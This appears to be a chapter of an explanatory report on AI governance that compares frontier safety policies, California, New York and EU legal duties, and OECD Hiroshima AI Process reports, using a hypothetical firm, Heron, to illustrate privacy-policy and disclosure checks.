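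*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that work. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 52%. Companies generally failed to set a numerical risk tolerance or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

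### Where the law now requires a policy

Principle five is voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of it into legal duties for the largest developers. Companies sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter |
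|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the duty to publish a policy applies above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, on much the same test | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A frontier safety policy, any material change with reasons within 30 days, and a report with each new model | A frontier safety policy | Summaries of the policy and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; fuller versions go to the EU's AI Office |
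| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the policy it publishes, so violating that policy can now lead to a fine. However, California lets the developer choose its own thresholds. A company can lawfully weaken a threshold if it publishes the change and a reason in time, and a fine of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. The EU has more leverage, because its fines grow with turnover and the AI Office sees material that the public does not. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta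 did in 2025, still has to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act in some other way.

Someone checking a developer's promises may need to read both its voluntary safety policy and its legal compliance documents, because a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be harder to enforce. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

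### Checklist items that remain open

A good frontier safety policy largely satisfies items 2, 5, 7 and 12 of the checklist for principle five (a risk management policy, mitigation measures, processes to carry them out, and publication), but only for the harms it covers. Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None specifically covers offensive hacking or nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which the G7 lists in Action 1. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do have thresholds for hacking.

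Privacy (items 4 and 13), bias, discrimination and false answers need separate policies. Heron's chatbot could expose the data of 200 people a month without coming near any of the three companies' thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges that its scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks, and it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The scaling policy gives staff a protected way to report breaches but has no clause on training them (item 8).

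## Publishing the policies and judging what is published

A developer can meet the checklist's disclosure items by posting its policies on its own website, but readers then have to search for them, and every company organizes its material differently. At the G7's request, the OECD created a common questionnaire, the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework.

### How a developer files a report

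Heron would answer every question online and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD would then publish the whole report under Heron's name, and Heron would have to file a new one within twelve months.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organization is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

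The OECD may remove an organization from its list of participants if the organization:

- turns out not to be based in an eligible country
- has not completed a report for more than a year
- misses the deadline for answering a follow-up request
- acts out of line with its report, or has given inaccurate information

Only the last ground concerns substance. The OECD does not verify answers, so a false one will probably go uncorrected until an employee, a journalist or a regulator exposes it.

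### The questions closest to principle five

Version 1 of the questionnaire dates from February 2025 and has seven sections. Five of its questions correspond closely to principle five and Action 5. In the OECD's numbering, they are:

- 3c: Does the organization disclose privacy policies on personal data, user prompts or outputs?
- 4a: How has it built AI risk management into its governance, and when does it update its policies?
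- 4b: Does it train the relevant staff in those policies, and how?
- 4c: Does it communicate its risk management policies to users or the public, and how?
- 4h: Does it use international standards or best practices for these policies?

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting form on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organizations that put AI systems to use), so that each can focus on the questions for its role. It also covers AI agents and is simpler for small firms to complete. Several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Readers can count the companies that report a practice and read how each one does it, though a company can still tick a box for something it barely does.

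### Anthropic and Microsoft on the same five questions

Anthropic and Microsoft both filed version 1 reports on 15 April 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which gives page counts for every report, lists Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) at 10 pages and Microsoft's report at 60. The table compares the two reports.

| Question | Anthropic | Microsoft |
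|---|---|---|
| 3c. Privacy policies | Points to its Transparency Hub and Privacy Center | Describes a dashboard where account holders can see and delete personal data and stored conversations; points to its privacy statement |
| 4a. Governance and updates | Explains its status as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission; points to its scaling policy; does not say when it updates policies | Dates its main AI standard, its 2023 rules for generative AI and its February 2025 frontier policy; gives no schedule for updates |
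| 4b. Training | All staff take security and privacy training when hired and every year, and learn about the scaling policy when they join | 99% of employees had completed an ethics course that covers responsible AI by 22 January 2025 |
| 4c. Public communication | Points to its scaling policy | Names four published resources |
| 4h. Standards | Points to other pages; names no standard | Names the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with a certificate for two Copilot products |

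Of Anthropic's five answers, only the one on training fully states a practice. The answer on governance partly states one, and the other three refer readers elsewhere. All five passed the OECD's check for completeness.

Answers like these can hide good work as well as bad. Anthropic's answer on standards doesn't mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which the company had announced three months earlier, though a diligent reader would find it on Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page. Linked documents can also change. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, so someone who follows the old link may now find a policy that did not exist when the company filed its report.

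Microsoft gives more details that readers can check. It names the two executives who lead its Responsible AI Council, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, and says the council meets quarterly. It also says that in 2024 employees referred 396 cases to an internal team for sensitive uses of AI, but it does not say how many of those projects the team refused or changed. Most of these details appear under the question on training, where someone looking for governance might miss them.

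It does describe a few cases at length, including Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary in a radiologist's report. After the review, the feature was off by default, and a draft could enter a patient's record only with the radiologist's approval. By the end of a public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. But Microsoft gives no error rate, and a tired radiologist can accept a draft that leaves out a tumor. The case is good evidence that the review process operates, but weaker evidence that the tool is safe.

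Both companies filed new reports in 2026, so these answers do not show which of them discloses more today.

### What the 2025 reports had in common

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers the first 20 organizations to report. The OECD (2025) said in its press release that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. However, the analysis relies on companies' own descriptions, and large firms can also afford more people to write them. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed the wide variation among the reports partly to the unstructured form.

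Bogen and colleagues studied the framework for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. A third relied heavily on links, and about a third referred readers back to earlier answers instead of answering each question in full. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. A reader comparing two reports may therefore be comparing one company's overall practices with another's practices for a particular model.

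Companies tended to say they had privacy policies without explaining their practices, such as how they mask personal details in training data. Their answers on accountability and risk were even less detailed. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions, many of which take the form "Does your organization do X?" and invite little more than a yes.

Most organizations also failed to separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. If Heron writes that "independent experts test our models before release", that could describe every release since 2024, one trial last spring, or a plan for next year. Few companies gave error rates or test scores that would help a reader decide.

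One of the study's sharper criticisms is that some of the most closely watched developers gave less detail than they could have and pointed to documents of their own choosing. This criticism deserves some weight because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings. The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the reports. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not represent the wider AI community.

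### Who has reported under version 2.0

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page listed 35 reports under the new version by 19 November 2026. The OECD published 31 of them on 2 October. They include reports from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google.

More than 50 organizations pledged in May to report, but only about 20 had done so by 19 November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not fulfilled that pledge. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so the OECD could already delist it for lateness. Meta and xAI do not appear to have reported under either version.

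Of the 31 organizations in the OECD's analysis of the new reports, 26 build or deploy AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of those 26 report specific practices for finding the risks of agents, and 16 explain how their risk management across the lifecycle covers agents. Only eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

The difference matters for a product like Heron's hacking agent. A test of the model alone would measure how well it finds flaws in software, but would not reveal that a customer had connected the agent to a hospital's live network. The OECD's figures are based on what organizations report, so some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without saying so, and some of the eight may do it badly.

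### Ranking, audits and the benefits of reporting

Bogen and colleagues want reports that readers can compare. They recommend more structured questions, some numerical measures, and filters for a company's size and role. They would also like each report to show which parts an outsider has audited, who did the audit, when, and what the auditor found.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first organizations to report and proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports, but participants objected. The objection has some merit. According to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, the interviews also showed that companies write for different audiences, so a single score would cover documents with different purposes. A score might also reward good writing, or place a tiny consultancy's nine-page report below Microsoft's 60-page one only because Microsoft had more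 staff time. But Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with weak practices have their own reasons to avoid comparison.

Even if few outsiders read the report, filling in the form can also help an organization clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. If a ranking deterred small firms from reporting, they would lose this benefit. But fewer than half of the 17 organizations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report by the time of the Brookings study, so the benefit cannot be a strong incentive for everyone.

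Publishing the details of audits looks like the better next step. It requires no ranking, and it would show readers which claims someone has checked. The tick boxes in version 2.0 make reports somewhat easier to compare, but the OECD did not list audits among that version's main changes.

### What a privacy policy has to tell users

Principle five mentions personal data, user prompts and system outputs. For each of these, a useful privacy policy should cover six points:

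- **Training:** whether the company trains models on the material. Heron's policy should cover uploaded files and the chatbot's replies as well as typed prompts, since a reply can repeat a user's diagnosis.
- **Default setting:** whether training happens unless the user objects, or only if the user agrees. Many people never open the settings, so the default will decide most cases.
- **Retention:** how long the company keeps the material, in days, and what exceptions it makes, for example to investigate abuse.
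- **Human review:** whether employees or contractors may read conversations, and for what purpose.
- **Deletion:** what happens when a user deletes a chat. Heron can erase its stored copy, but it can't easily remove the chat's influence from a model it has already trained, and the policy should admit this.
- **Transfer:** who else may receive the material, including suppliers, public authorities and anyone who buys the company.

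The policy should also cover people who have never used the product, such as someone whose home address is in the training data.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers several of these points. ChatGPT users could opt out of having their content used to improve models, delete their data, or use a temporary mode whose chats OpenAI deleted after 30 days. OpenAI also said it filtered out websites that mainly collect personal information and trained its models to refuse requests for private details. It gave this information under a general question on privacy (2f) and answered 3c mostly with links, so a reader who went straight to 3c would have missed it.

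The industry norm was opt-out rather than opt-in. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four seemed to include children's chats. Some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. OpenAI's report is consistent with the main finding, but both documents date from 2025, and a developer can change a default in a day. Anyone repeating the finding now would need to check each company's current policy and product setting first.

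The transfer of user data is easy to overlook until a company fails. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. State attorneys general objected to the sale of users' conversations (TechSpot, 2026, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. When Character.AI announced the result, it said that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

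The sale of a company is a hard case for principle five because the company could publish a clear policy and still leave its users exposed. Suppose Heron states in its policy that it may transfer chats to a buyer if it sells the business. Heron has disclosed its policy, as the G7 asks, but a user who told the chatbot about an affair may be horrified when a company she has never heard of acquires the conversation. A better policy would bind the buyer to the same terms and give users notice and time to delete their chats before the sale. Deleting chats soon after they are made protects users more reliably, because even a bankrupt company can't sell chats it no longer has.

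### Reusing evidence prepared for the EU

A developer that already follows the EU's rules can reuse part of that work. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) compared version 2.0 of the form with the AI Act and its Code of Practice. It found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. EU evidence should therefore help with about 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58), though the developer will have to add to it where the match is only partial.

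Heron might give the EU's AI Office a full account of how its agent breaks into networks, but the OECD publishes every HAIP report and tells organizations to leave out confidential or sensitive information. Heron would need to write a public version that includes the test result and the decision but omits the method of attack. It also cannot use a HAIP report as proof of compliance in Europe, because the OECD states that taking part does not amount to complying with any other framework.

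### A short test for readers

Even detailed policies can omit basic facts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A reader with ten minutes and a developer's policy or report can look for five things:

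1. **A named decision-maker.** Which person or job title can stop a release? "Our leadership team" is too vague to hold anyone responsible.
2. **A number or threshold.** What result would make the company act? Microsoft's 396 cases show how busy its reviewers were, but a reader also needs to know what makes them refuse a project.
3. **A date.** When did the practice start, and when did the company last review it? Without a date, a plan can pass for a practice.
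4. **Proof of use.** Has the policy ever changed a decision? A delayed launch or a feature that the company withdrew is better evidence than a description of the process.
5. **An outside check.** Who from outside the company examined the claim, what did they see, and what did they find? A certificate counts only for the products within its scope.

Suppose Heron writes, "We regularly review our chatbot for privacy risks and take appropriate action." The sentence fails on all five counts. Heron could instead write, "Our chief risk officer restricts the chatbot if tests show more than 100 leaks of personal data a month. She restricted it on 9 March 2026, after a test showed 140. An outside auditor checked the test and the decision in June, and the findings are on our website." A reader may still think 100 leaks a month is far too many, but can now challenge the figure and knows which officer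 to ask about it.
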